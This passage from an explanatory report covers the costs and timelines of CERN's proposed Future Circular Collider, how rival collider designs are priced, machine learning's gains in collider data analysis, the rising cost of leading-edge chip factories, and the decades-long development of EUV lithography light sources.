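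The LHC's funding was steadier as well. CERN answers to a council of its member states, which usually decides by consensus, so the project did not depend on an annual vote. *Europe's Future Circular Collider could revolutionize particle physics* (Canelli, 2026) reports that CERN still had to cut roughly 800 permanent staff during construction to absorb the cost. The United States, having lost its own machine, contributed around half a billion dollars. Money from non-member states let CERN build the full 14 TeV design in one stage instead of two.

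According to Riordan, CERN's collider was the smaller bet of the two, it had an experienced team in place, and its funders could not cancel it in a single budget vote. Canelli, a physicist who represents Switzerland on scientific matters at the CERN Council, understates these differences. Canelli thinks the two colliders were the same kind of bet and that Europe was simply more willing to finish its machine.

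### The Future Circular Collider

In May 2026 the CERN Council unanimously adopted a strategy that names the electron–positron Future Circular Collider (FCC-ee) as the preferred successor to the LHC. The FCC-ee would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, in a new 91 km tunnel under France and Switzerland. It would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, about $19 billion.

The proposed electron collider is meant to make more precise measurements, at collision energies of 0.088 to 0.365 TeV, under 3 per cent of the LHC's. Electrons have no parts, so their collisions are much cleaner than those of protons, and the machine would produce enormous numbers of them. LEP made about 10 million Z bosons, heavy particles that carry the weak nuclear force, while several of the proposed electron rings are meant to produce a trillion. Physicists also want to measure how strongly the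 Higgs boson interacts with other particles to about one part in a thousand, compared with a few per cent for the best measurements they expect from the upgraded LHC. The cost of a frontier machine can therefore rise even when its collision energy, the most familiar measure of the frontier, falls.

Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of future collider options*, break the price down as follows, in billions of Swiss francs at 2024 prices:

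| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Civil engineering | 6.16 |
| Main ring and the booster that feeds it | 4.14 |
| Technical infrastructure (power, cooling and so on) | 2.84 |
| Experiments | 1.59 |
| Smaller accelerators and transfer lines | 0.59 |
| Total | 15.32 |

This pays for operation up to 0.24 TeV, and reaching the top energy would cost another 1.26 billion. Civil engineering accounts for 40 per cent of the total. Tunnel excavation alone accounts for slightly more than a third, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026).

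Scaling back the machine would save little because it would still need the tunnel. A reduced version would have two collision points instead of four, 40 per cent less power in its accelerating system and no programme to study the top quark, the heaviest known particle. It would cost only about 15 per cent less.

CERN had cheaper ways to study the Higgs boson. Arduini and colleagues estimate that two linear electron–positron colliders would cost 8.1 billion and 9.3 billion francs. Civil engineering accounts for about two-thirds of the cost difference between each of them and the FCC-ee. But the FCC-ee would serve four experiments at once instead of two, and at the energies best suited to studying the Higgs it would deliver more collisions per unit of electricity. Its tunnel could also later hold a proton collider. The 15.3 billion francs is the price of the programme that Europe's physicists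 prefer, and a Higgs factory could cost considerably less.

CERN can't pay for the next collider out of its own budget. It needs several billion francs more, and many of its member states are spending more on defence. Private donors, including the Breakthrough Prize Foundation and the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, have pledged $1 billion, the first private gifts to a major CERN project. The Council has asked for a funding plan so that it can decide by 2028 whether to build the collider, and CERN says the decision will also take account of public consultations in France and Switzerland.

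China's rival design, the Circular Electron Positron Collider, would have a 100 km ring, but it is not in the country's financial plan for 2026–30. Yifang Wang, who leads the project, told Physics Today that his colleagues will seek government support to join CERN's FCC-ee, and will try again with their own collider if CERN has not approved it by 2029.

If the Council approves the project, the tunnel and other civil works would run from 2033 to 2041, and the first physics would come in 2048, according to Arduini and colleagues' report. The pace depends on staffing as well as money, because CERN wants to run the upgraded LHC until the end of 2041 and needs many of the same staff to install and start up the new machine.

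The proton collider would follow in the same tunnel, with physics starting in 2074. It would cost another 19.1 billion francs, excluding its experiments, with about 10 billion of that going to magnets. Civil engineering would cost only 0.5 billion, because the expensive digging would already be done. Arduini and colleagues estimate that if Europe skipped the electron machine, the proton collider could start in 2055, 19 years earlier.

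Even the fast schedule includes 15 years of magnet production. Before that, engineers have to show that niobium-tin magnets work at the full length of 15 metres, which Arduini and colleagues expect to take 15 years. They allow 25 years to develop magnets made of high-temperature superconductors, which could reach higher fields. Better design might help most in these parts of the schedule, since each failed prototype adds expense and delay. CERN also hopes for a threefold improvement in the cost and industrial supply of the niobium-tin conductor, partly by bringing in more manufacturers. That would lower the price of the proton machine without changing its energy.

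### Pricing rival designs on the same terms

Collider prices are hard to compare because each team uses its own rules to estimate them. The Chinese team estimated its ring at $4.6 billion, while CERN's team estimated a very similar one at $12 billion, excluding staff costs. In 2021 and 2022, American particle physicists held a planning exercise called Snowmass and set up a task force to price all the proposals in the same way. *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders* (Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports the task force's results, which place both rings at $12–18 billion.

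The task force split each machine into about 30 quantities, such as kilometres of tunnel, strength and length of magnets, and number of cryogenic plants. It applied the same prices to every proposal, whatever the country. It also allowed for the fact that things get cheaper as factories make more of them. The cost of the nth copy of a component is

c(n) = c(1) / n^b

where c(1) is the cost of the first copy and b is usually between 0.2 and 0.4. If b is 0.3, the thousandth magnet costs about an eighth as much as the first. Summing over all the copies gives a total of roughly c(1) × n^(1−b) / (1−b), so the thousand magnets together cost about as much as 180 first ones. Doubling the number of magnets raises the bill by 62 per cent.

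Besides the fixed costs that Shiltsev pointed to, this is another reason why the cost of a collider rises more slowly than its size.

To check its model, the task force used it to estimate the costs of six recent accelerators, including the LHC and some still under construction. The estimates came within 20 per cent of the known costs. All six used established technology, however, so the check is weak evidence that the model is accurate for machines that nobody has built.

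The table gives cost ranges for several proposals, in billions of 2021 dollars. The ranges leave out inflation during construction and any reserve for unexpected costs, so the final costs would be higher.

| Collider | Collision energy | Construction cost | Years to first physics | Electric power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC-ee | 0.24 TeV | 12–18 | 13–18 | 290 MW |
| Muon ring | 3 TeV | 7–12 | 19–24 | about 230 MW |
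| Linear electron–positron, superconducting cavities (ILC) | 3 TeV | 18–30 | 19–24 | about 400 MW |
| Linear electron–positron, copper cavities (CLIC) | 3 TeV | 18–30 | 19–24 | about 550 MW |
| Muon ring | 10 TeV | 12–18 | over 25 | about 300 MW |
| Linear electron–positron, laser-driven plasma | 15 TeV | 18–80 | over 25 | about 1,030 MW |
| Proton ring (FCC-hh) | 100 TeV | 30–50 | over 25 | about 560 MW |

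A 10 TeV muon collider has roughly the reach of a 100 TeV proton collider for some processes, and the task force expects it to cost less than half as much. On these figures, a better method of reaching the next energy frontier could save more than $15 billion.

The cost estimate for the muon collider is also one of the least certain. The collider's developers gave the task force no estimate of their own, and the task force expects more than ten years of research before a project could start. Arduini and colleagues go further, saying the design is not yet mature enough to give sufficient confidence in its feasibility. They estimate that the necessary accelerator research would take about 300 million francs and 1,800 person-years over a decade. Excluding labour, that is about 2 per cent of the price of the FCC-ee, which seems a modest amount to find out whether the cheaper collider would work.

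The plasma estimate is so wide because nobody knows what suitable lasers will cost. Roser and colleagues think their figures for future technologies are probably too high, and that research before construction could reduce some of them by significant factors. This is plausible for lasers, whose price depends on industrial progress. But developers of big machines have often underestimated costs, as the Super Collider's did.

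A stranger proposal would put a 500 TeV proton ring in 2,100 km of underwater pipe in the Gulf of Mexico. Its designers use weak, simple magnets and estimate the cost at $35.4 billion. The task force classed the design as an unreviewed list of parameters, so the figure deserves little trust. The design does illustrate how far the ring formula lets designers trade magnet strength for length.

### What AI has done for existing colliders

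Machine learning has already made colliders more productive, mainly by improving data analysis. Most collisions at the LHC are irrelevant to a search for a particular rare process, but some of them resemble it. Physicists call these lookalikes background. They train algorithms on simulated collisions to distinguish background from the rare process, using dozens of measurements at once, such as the directions and energies of the outgoing particles.

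Physicists measure the sensitivity of a search in standard deviations, which express how far the signal stands out from random fluctuations in the background. By convention, they claim a discovery at five. Suppose that a search picks out s signal events and b background events per unit of data. After N units of data it has sN signal events, and the background fluctuates by about √(bN). The sensitivity is the ratio:

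sN / √(bN) = (s / √b) × √N

Sensitivity therefore grows as the square root of the data. An algorithm that rejects more background while keeping the signal raises the sensitivity, s/√b. Achieving the same k-fold gain with more data alone would take k² times as many collisions.

In a 2018 review in Nature, Alexander Radovic and colleagues collected five comparisons of analyses with and without machine learning. One was a search by ATLAS, one of the LHC's two big general-purpose experiments, for Higgs bosons decaying into pairs of tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron. Machine learning raised the search's sensitivity from 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations, a factor of 1.36. Sensitivity grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so ATLAS would have needed 1.36², or 1.85, times as many collisions to get the same result without machine learning, and would have had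 to run for almost twice as long. Across the five comparisons, the equivalent extra data ranged from 15 to 125 per cent.

The reviewers picked analyses in which machine learning had helped a lot, so a typical gain may be smaller. The gains also have a limit, because for any set of measurements there is a statistically optimal way to separate signal from background. An algorithm that reaches it can't improve without new information from the detector. Extra data also stop helping at the square-root rate once uncertainty about the detector or the theory outweighs random fluctuations.

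Better analysis cannot raise the collision energy, which is set by the magnets and the ring. Making a particle takes energy in proportion to its mass, so if a particle is too heavy for the LHC to make, no algorithm can find it in the data. Particles become very rare well below that mass limit, because typically only about a tenth of the protons' energy is available to make something new. Extra sensitivity helps find these rare particles, but it extends the search to heavier ones only slowly, because collisions quickly become rarer at higher energies.

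Physicists can also look for heavy particles indirectly, through the small changes they cause in processes at lower energies. For a particle of mass M, the change often shrinks as 1/M². Precision improves with the square root of the amount of data, so the highest detectable mass grows only as the fourth root. Collecting 85 per cent more data would therefore raise it by about 17 per cent. A 100 TeV proton ring would have about seven times the LHC's energy. Roser and colleagues estimate that, with enough collisions, it could directly detect new particles about seven times as heavy as the LHC can, and that it could reach 70 per cent of that mass with far fewer collisions.

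## Why does a leading-edge chip factory cost tens of billions of dollars?

A factory for the most advanced chips now costs more than CERN's proposed electron collider. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that a 2 nm plant able to start 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion, compared with about $20 billion for a similar 3 nm plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. A wafer is a thin silicon disc, now 300 mm wide, on which a factory makes many chips at once. Labels such as 3 nm and 2 nm, called process nodes, refer to successive generations of manufacturing technology and no longer to a measured length on the chip.

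Chip companies build new factories all the time, so there is a long record of factory prices for testing a rule about costs. By contrast, only one laboratory in the world is likely to build the next big collider.

### Rock's law

According to the usual form of Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. The economics blog Conversable Economist reports that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, attributed the rule to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. The blog dates the rule to about the same time as Moore's law, in 1965, which looks too early because Intel was founded in 1968.

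In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) called the rising cost "another exponential" but gave no doubling time and did not mention Rock. His best evidence was the price of equipment. A typical machine cost about $12,000 when Intel set up its first factory in 1968, and he expected a lithography machine to cost $12 million within a couple of years, which implies a doubling about every 2.9 years. The newer machines processed no more wafers per hour, but each wafer had 16 times the area, so equipment cost for a given area of silicon had risen about 60-fold.

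Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, recalled that Intel's first $3 million paid for its first plant and the development of its first products. In an interview the same year with Gibbs (1997), *Gordon E. Moore*, he put the total investment in an Intel plant in Albuquerque at $2.7 billion. From the first plant to the Albuquerque one, the cost doubled about every three years, faster than Rock's law.

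Cost growth then slowed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025. If a 2 nm plant costs $28 billion, the cost has doubled only about every eight years since 1997. At Rock's rate it would have reached about $350 billion. The average doubling time over the whole 57 years is 4.3 years, close to Rock's law, but that average combines a fast period with a slow one. The pace may have picked up again recently. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at 5 nm, which TSMC began producing in 2020. An increase from $16 billion to $28 billion in about five years means the cost doubles about every six years.

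Factories differ in size, so dividing the cost by the number of wafers a plant can start each month gives a fairer comparison. Moore's 1997 figures are for 5,000 wafers a week, or about 21,700 a month. Wafers were then 200 mm wide, and a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so the last column scales the older figure up to match.

| Process | Date | Capital per monthly wafer | Same, per 300 mm wafer |
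|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 micron, 200 mm wafers | 1997 | $58,000 | $130,000 |
| 0.18 micron, 300 mm wafers (Moore's forecast) | about 2000 | $92,000 | $92,000 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $560,000 | $560,000 |

The capital needed to process a given area of silicon rose about 4.3-fold between 1997 and 2025. American consumer prices roughly doubled over the same period, so the real increase was about twofold.

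A change of method can counter rising capital costs. Moore expected 300 mm wafers to make factories more expensive but reduce the capital needed per unit of wafer area by almost 30 per cent, because many machines process a large wafer about as quickly as a small one. Two years earlier, he had written that there was little room left to improve manufacturing efficiency. The industry later tried to move to 450 mm wafers but gave up, partly because nobody wanted to pay for redesigning every machine.

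### What the money buys

Equipment accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the price of a leading-edge factory, by a common industry rule of thumb. The rest pays for the building, a clean room where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and the systems that supply power, gases and very pure water.

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each patterned layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the design. Other machines etch away material, deposit new material and polish the surface flat. Then the wafer goes round again for the next layer. The number of machines of each type that a factory needs is

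machines = wafers per hour × passes per wafer / wafers each machine handles per hour

A plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month starts about 68 an hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each wafer passes 20 times through a type of machine that handles 100 wafers an hour, so the plant needs 14 of these machines. If the next node takes 23 passes, the plant needs 16. If each new machine also costs 25 per cent more, the total cost of these machines rises by 43 per cent, even though the plant starts the same number of wafers.

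The consultancy BCG reports that each major node has historically had 5 to 15 per cent more mask layers than the one before, which compounds to roughly two to five times as many layers over a dozen nodes. More layers require more machines, which need a larger clean room, a stronger building and more supporting equipment underneath. Staff numbers barely change because the factories are already highly automated.

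Extra layers can't account for all of IBS's 40 per cent cost increase from 3 nm to 2 nm. If the number of passes rose by 5 to 15 per cent, the cost per pass must have risen by another 22 to 33 per cent. IBS attributes the increase to the larger number of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are among the most expensive in the factory. TSMC's transistors also changed at 2 nm. They consist of stacked thin sheets of silicon with the gate, the part that switches the current, wrapped all the way around each sheet. Making them takes new steps and tools.

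A new transistor design also makes old equipment less useful. Bajarin estimates that chipmakers could reuse 60 to 70 per cent of their equipment at the last major transition, but that this share is falling sharply at the newest nodes. A company that reuses two-thirds of its machines buys only the remaining third, so losing that option can sharply raise its costs even when the price of a new factory stays the same. TSMC still saves money at 3 nm by converting 5 nm equipment.

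Physics makes fine patterns hard to print, but manufacturers can choose how to print them. BCG expected factories opening in 2026 to cost $35–43 billion over ten years, including operation, which was 33 to 66 per cent more than at the time of its study. One of the two main reasons it gave was the rapid adoption of a new kind of lithography machine at about twice the price of the old one. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was still working with the maker to improve the new machine's cost and maturity. TSMC has reached 2 nm production without depending on it, so at least this part of the expected increase was a design choice.

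### More expensive capacity, or more of it?

Large investment announcements usually reflect both a higher price per unit of capacity and more capacity. IBS's estimates are for two plants that each start 50,000 wafers a month, so the rise from $400,000 to $560,000 per monthly wafer is not due to size. At the higher price, a 2 nm plant twice as big would cost about $56 billion.

TSMC (2026) reported capital spending of $40.9 billion for 2025. In July 2026 it raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, 47 to 56 per cent more than it spent in 2025. In October it kept that budget and said it would spend more in 2026–28 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC had spent $40.64 billion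 by the end of September. It would therefore need to spend at least $19 billion in the fourth quarter, a record, to reach the bottom of the range.

Wei attributed the higher budget mainly to demand, and secondly to the inflated prices TSMC now pays for its tools. A rough calculation supports that ranking. Even if TSMC had moved all its spending from 3 nm to 2 nm in a single year, the change would account for a 40 per cent increase, based on IBS's figures. TSMC is also building three more 3 nm factories, so the shift to a more expensive node explains less than that. Much of the increase must pay for extra capacity, though tool prices may have risen since IBS made its estimate.

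About 70 to 80 per cent of the 2026 budget goes to advanced processes. At $560,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity, that money would buy capacity for some 75,000 to 91,000 wafers a month, or between one and a half and two of IBS's hypothetical factories. This comparison is rough, since the budget also covers other nodes and machines for later years.

TSMC's plans for Arizona provide another check on IBS's estimates. In 2024, when the US government awarded it up to $6.6 billion in subsidies, TSMC planned to spend about $65 billion on three factories, or roughly $22 billion each. The planned total has since grown to $265 billion. Wei said the latest $100 billion would probably pay for four or more plants, including some that only package finished chips, which would put the average at no more than $25 billion. These averages are close to IBS's estimates but only weakly confirm them, because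 TSMC did not say how many wafers each plant would make.

### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

For most of the industry's history, factories could get more expensive without making chips more expensive. Moore remembered selling his first transistors for about $1.50 each around 1959, when a good one cost $5 or $6. By 1997, $6 bought a memory chip with more than 16 million transistors. He compared the business to selling real estate. Silicon had sold for very roughly a billion dollars an acre throughout his career, while each generation fitted more transistors on the same area.

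What matters to the buyer is

cost per working transistor = wafer cost / (transistors per wafer × yield)

where yield is the share of chips that work. If a new node raises the cost of a wafer by 50 per cent, it has to fit 50 per cent more working transistors on the wafer just to break even.

IBS expected a 2 nm wafer to cost $30,000, compared with $20,000 at 3 nm. TSMC claims that its 2 nm process is only about 15 per cent denser than its improved 3 nm process. If the forecast and the claim are both right, each transistor will cost about 30 per cent more. With a rival forecast of $25,000 per wafer, the increase is about 9 per cent. The next full node, A14, is expected to be close to 20 per cent denser, so at equal yield its transistors will be cheaper only if its wafers cost less than about 20 per cent more than 2 nm wafers.

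Analysts have argued since about 2012 about whether newer processes still make transistors cheaper. In the mid-2010s, IBS maintained that the 28 nm process, which entered production in 2011, would be the last to do so. Intel disagreed. In 2017 it published figures showing that its cost per transistor was still falling at 14 nm, and it forecast another drop at 10 nm. Intel's 10 nm process then ran years late because of poor yields, which undermined the forecast but not the figures for earlier processes.

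Bajarin thinks the cost per transistor, already almost flat, has now started to rise. His proprietary model estimates the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.4 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, a successor to 2 nm. He gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens, and is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures.

The share of chips that work depends heavily on their size. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips without one is about e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 per cent of chips of 1 square centimetre would work, but only 45 per cent of chips of 8 square centimetres. Designers reduce the loss by including spare circuits. They can also build a large processor from several small chips and make the less demanding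 ones on older, cheaper nodes. Bajarin's figures are for large single chips, so they probably overstate the increase for a phone processor.

Much of this evidence also mixes the cost of making a wafer with its price. If a factory runs full for five years and its whole price is spread over the 3 million wafers it makes, the capital cost is about $6,700 per wafer for IBS's 3 nm plant and $9,300 for its 2 nm plant. The $2,700 difference is only about a quarter of the $10,000 increase in wafer price that IBS expected. The rest would have to come from extra materials and processing, research or profit. TSMC kept 67.7 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the second quarter of 2026, so its prices were well above those costs.

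IBS's cost estimates may also be too high. It put the cost of Apple's 3 nm phone chip at $50, but Tom's Hardware, using the same wafer price and a plausible chip size and yield, got about $40. For a similar chip at 2 nm, Tom's Hardware got $60, compared with IBS's $85.

This evidence suggests that the rapid fall in cost per transistor ended in the 2010s and that the cost probably rises at 2 nm for the largest chips, though outsiders can't determine by how much. Buyers accept this because a newer chip also does more work per unit of electricity. Bajarin argues that AI companies are the first customers large enough to absorb the higher cost, and that without them further advances in chipmaking would have been much more limited.

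### The firms that remain

In 1995 Moore expected money to limit the industry before technology did, because costs were rising much faster than revenue. Two years later he was less worried. He told Gibbs that people had once feared only a couple of companies could afford a billion-dollar factory, and now "we all build them".

In the early 2000s about two dozen companies made chips at the most advanced node. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do. Most other well-known chip companies, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, design their chips and pay someone else to make them. Conversable Economist, summarising work by Brian Albrecht and colleagues, explains that an independent manufacturer can pool orders from many designers, keep its machines busy and spread its research costs over all of them. Such a manufacturer typically spends 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue on capital. By its own forecasts, TSMC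 will take in about $176 billion in 2026, so this year's capital budget is about 35 per cent of revenue. Its factories have become much more expensive, but not relative to its revenue.

Money alone does not get a company into this group. Asked about Samsung's large profits and Intel's support from the US government, Wei replied that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more. Choosing a manufacturer, he said, was not like buying milk from a different shop, because customers have to learn the process, make test chips and reserve capacity, which takes about five years. Elon Musk says his companies will build and run a chip complex called Terafab, which would test this view, although TSMC may sublease part of it, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026).

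### How long it takes to build one

TSMC's 5 nm plant in Tainan, Taiwan, took a little over two years to go from groundbreaking in January 2018 to volume production in the second quarter of 2020. Its first Arizona plant, which makes chips on a closely related 4 nm process, took about three and a half years, from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024.

Some of the gap comes from building on a new site. BCG estimates that expanding or refitting an existing plant saves one to two years, and finds that companies build faster where they have built before and have experienced workers and suppliers. The United States had built few leading-edge factories in recent years, so it had few people with the necessary skills. In 2023, TSMC postponed the opening of its Arizona plant, citing a shortage of workers trained to install its equipment. The physics of making chips doesn't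 require these delays, so this report counts them as execution cost. Running factories abroad also costs more. TSMC expects its overseas plants to cut its gross margin by two to three percentage points in the next few years, and by three to four later.

A finished factory takes time to reach full output. Engineers have to find and remove the causes of defects, and each round of corrections is slow to check because a wafer takes roughly three months or more to go through all its steps. TSMC's 2 nm process provided 3 per cent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent in the third, almost a year after volume production began.

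Construction is only part of the wait for a new node. Wei says that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. TSMC overlaps nodes to shorten the interval between them, and plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028, three years after 2 nm. Building a factory as quickly in Arizona as in Tainan would save more than a year of construction, but most of the development work has to happen before the factory can make anything.

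## Why did extreme ultraviolet lithography take decades?

TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a chip process and bring it to volume production, but the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest layers of its chips took more than thirty. Researchers in Japan projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and the first phones with chips made using EUV went on sale in 2019. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only seller of EUV machines to chipmakers, had expected volume production in 2006.

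### Why chipmakers wanted shorter wavelengths

Diffraction, which limits the detail a telescope can show, also limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print:

smallest feature = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle at which light strikes the mask and the chemistry of the light-sensitive film. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, gives a typical k1 of 0.3 to 0.4 and a theoretical limit of 0.25.

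For 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, the limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. The table shows the same calculation for EUV and for a more typical k1 of 0.32.

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Smallest feature, k1 = 0.32 | Smallest feature, k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 46 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | 10 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | 6 nm |

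Immersion machines hold water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above 1, the maximum in air. Chipmakers lowered k1 to about 0.27 on these machines and printed features of 38 nm, so they had almost nothing left to gain at that wavelength.

The limit applies to a single exposure, but chipmakers can split one layer's pattern between two or more masks and print them in turn, a technique called multiple patterning. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013) reported that double patterning with immersion machines was already producing chips with 32 nm features. Each extra exposure adds steps and cost, but because the method worked, EUV had to be fast enough to print a layer more cheaply than several passes through older machines.

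### Mirrors, vacuum and tin

Almost everything absorbs 13.5 nm light, including air and glass, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and mirrors have to replace lenses. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project, the vacuum alone forced the company to reconsider its materials, because many of them release gas.

An EUV mirror is a stack of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary reflects a little light, and the layers are just thick enough for the reflections to reinforce one another. This works only in a narrow band of wavelengths around 13.5 nm, and even there each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. A typical machine has ten mirrors plus a reflective mask, so only about 2 per cent of the light (0.7¹¹) remains after all eleven reflections. The theoretical maximum for these coatings is about 75 per cent,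 which would leave about 4 per cent, so even perfect coatings would only roughly double the light.

Other losses in the optics reduce it further. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* estimates that printing 100 wafers an hour takes just over half a watt at the wafer and more than 200 watts from the source.

Producing those 200 watts was harder than designing the mirrors. ASML's source fires a carbon dioxide laser at droplets of molten tin about 27 micrometres wide, 50,000 times a second. A weak first pulse spreads each droplet into a flat mist, and a much stronger second pulse turns the mist into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The tin ions emit light at around 13.5 nm, which a curved mirror called the collector focuses into the machine. Tin also sprays onto the collector and makes it reflect less light, so hydrogen flows through the chamber to slow the tin and turn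 what has settled into a gas that pumps can remove.

*EUV Source for High Volume Manufacturing* (Fomenkov, 2017) describes a source whose laser delivers 21.5 kilowatts to the droplets. About 6 per cent of that becomes usable EUV light, and the collector reflects 41 per cent of what reaches it. More light misses the collector or is absorbed on the way, and ASML keeps a tenth of the power in reserve so that every chip receives the same dose. That leaves 250 watts, about 1.2 per cent of the laser's output. The laser also wastes most of the electricity it uses. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that one EUV machine uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about 1.2 megawatts.

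### From first images to first phones

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented his first EUV images in 1986 to an audience he remembered as highly sceptical. Two years later, Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California got such a hostile reception for a similar proposal that he vowed never to talk about it again. Hofman writes that William Brinkman of Bell Labs called Hawryluk a week later and then persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund research at the national laboratories.

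In 1997, Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to fund the work at three national laboratories. The programme was planned for three years but lasted six (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008, *EUV LLC*). It cost roughly $250 million, according to the newsletter writer Winston. Members began with six candidate approaches and met every six months to rate them. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* reports that they changed their minds over several rounds as results came in.

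ASML began its EUV programme in 1997 and started working with the American consortium two years later. In 2006 it shipped two prototypes, to research centres in Belgium and New York State, and in 2010 it sent a pre-production machine to Samsung. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for ASML's EUV research for five years and took stakes in the company. ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company that made its light sources, in 2013 and shipped its first production model the same year. Chipmakers began investing heavily in the machines in 2018, and in 2019 Samsung released a phone containing the first EUV-made chips to go on sale.

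### Watts promised and watts delivered

van Gerven (2025), in *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*, calls the lack of a strong enough light source by far the main reason why EUV entered production almost a decade after 2010, the date then planned. More light means a shorter exposure and more wafers per hour. By 2012 ASML was aiming for 250 watts, enough for about 125 wafers an hour.

The table compares what ASML and Cymer promised with what they had at the time. The figures come from the trade magazines IEEE Spectrum, EEJournal (2012), Laser Focus World and Semiconductor Digest's *EUV* (2014), from Fomenkov's presentations, and from van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026).

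| Date | Promised | Achieved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2011 | nearly 100 W by about the end of the year | upgrades to 11 W under way | IEEE Spectrum |
| March 2012 | 50 W in production that year | 50 W announced, 158 W in the laboratory | EEJournal |
| Early 2013 | | 40–55 W | Laser Focus World |
| 2014 | 125 wafers an hour in 2015 | 40–60 W | Semiconductor Digest |
| Early 2016 | 250 W by the end of the year | 200 W | IEEE Spectrum |
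| Late 2017 | 250 W machines shipping by the end of the year | 250 W demonstrated | Fomenkov |
| Late 2019 | a product about two years after a demonstration | 250 W at customers, 500 W in bursts of 15 milliseconds | Fomenkov |
| February 2026 | 1,000 W | 600 W in the strongest industrial source, 1,000 W as a proof of concept | van Gerven |

Reaching the 100 watts promised within six months took about four years. Michael Lercel, who had worked at Cymer before joining ASML, joked in 2017 that the date for 250 watts "was always next year", according to *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*.

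Announced power figures for light sources often came from laboratory tests and were a poor guide to performance in a factory. In the year Cymer announced 158 watts, its sources at chipmakers delivered 11 watts, and the machines using them printed at most seven wafers an hour. A source that briefly reaches high power can still be useless if its power fluctuates or if tin ruins the collector mirror.

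Fomenkov lists the changes that helped raise the source's output from 10 to more than 250 watts: laser power doubled from 20 to 40 kilowatts, the share of laser energy turned into useful light rose from 2 to 6 per cent, and the power held in reserve fell from 50 to 10 per cent. Together they multiply output by 2 × 3 × 1.8, or about 11. The remaining factor of 2.3 must have come mainly from losing less light on the way out of the source.

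Power has since grown much more slowly, by a factor of about 2.4 between 2017 and early 2026. The two-year rule also failed for the 500-watt bursts of 2019, because van Gerven still expected output to double to 600 watts during 2025. Those bursts were an early step, since they lasted milliseconds and had no dose control, and ASML's 1,000-watt result may be closer to a product. Michael Purvis, ASML's lead source technologist, told Reuters that the system meets all the requirements it would face at a customer. ASML expects the system to raise chip output by up to half by the end of the decade.

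### Where the time went

Part of the delay came from waiting for the right ideas, such as using a first pulse to spread the droplet, which did much to triple the efficiency. Engineers also had to choose between ways of making the light. According to Mizoguchi (2025), ASML's 2006 prototypes used an electrical discharge designed for about 10 watts. A few years later, a rival discharge source reached 34 watts, when a laser-driven prototype was already reported at 104.

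After 2012, progress seems to have depended more on building and testing than on new ideas. In Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Remains Elusive*, a Cymer manager named Farrar said of the trouble, "It is not physics; it is engineering." He had an interest in saying so, but the 158-watt result supports him because it shows that the method could make enough light, at least briefly. Cymer ran what he called learning cycles on three dedicated systems. This let it test three changes at once, but a change that depended on the outcome of another had to wait.

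Light reflected from the plasma travelled back into the laser and made it unstable. ASML and TRUMPF, the German company that makes the laser, built a module to block this light, and took nine months to turn the prototype into an industrial part. With the laser stable, ASML could cut the reserve needed for a steady dose from about 30 to 10 per cent.

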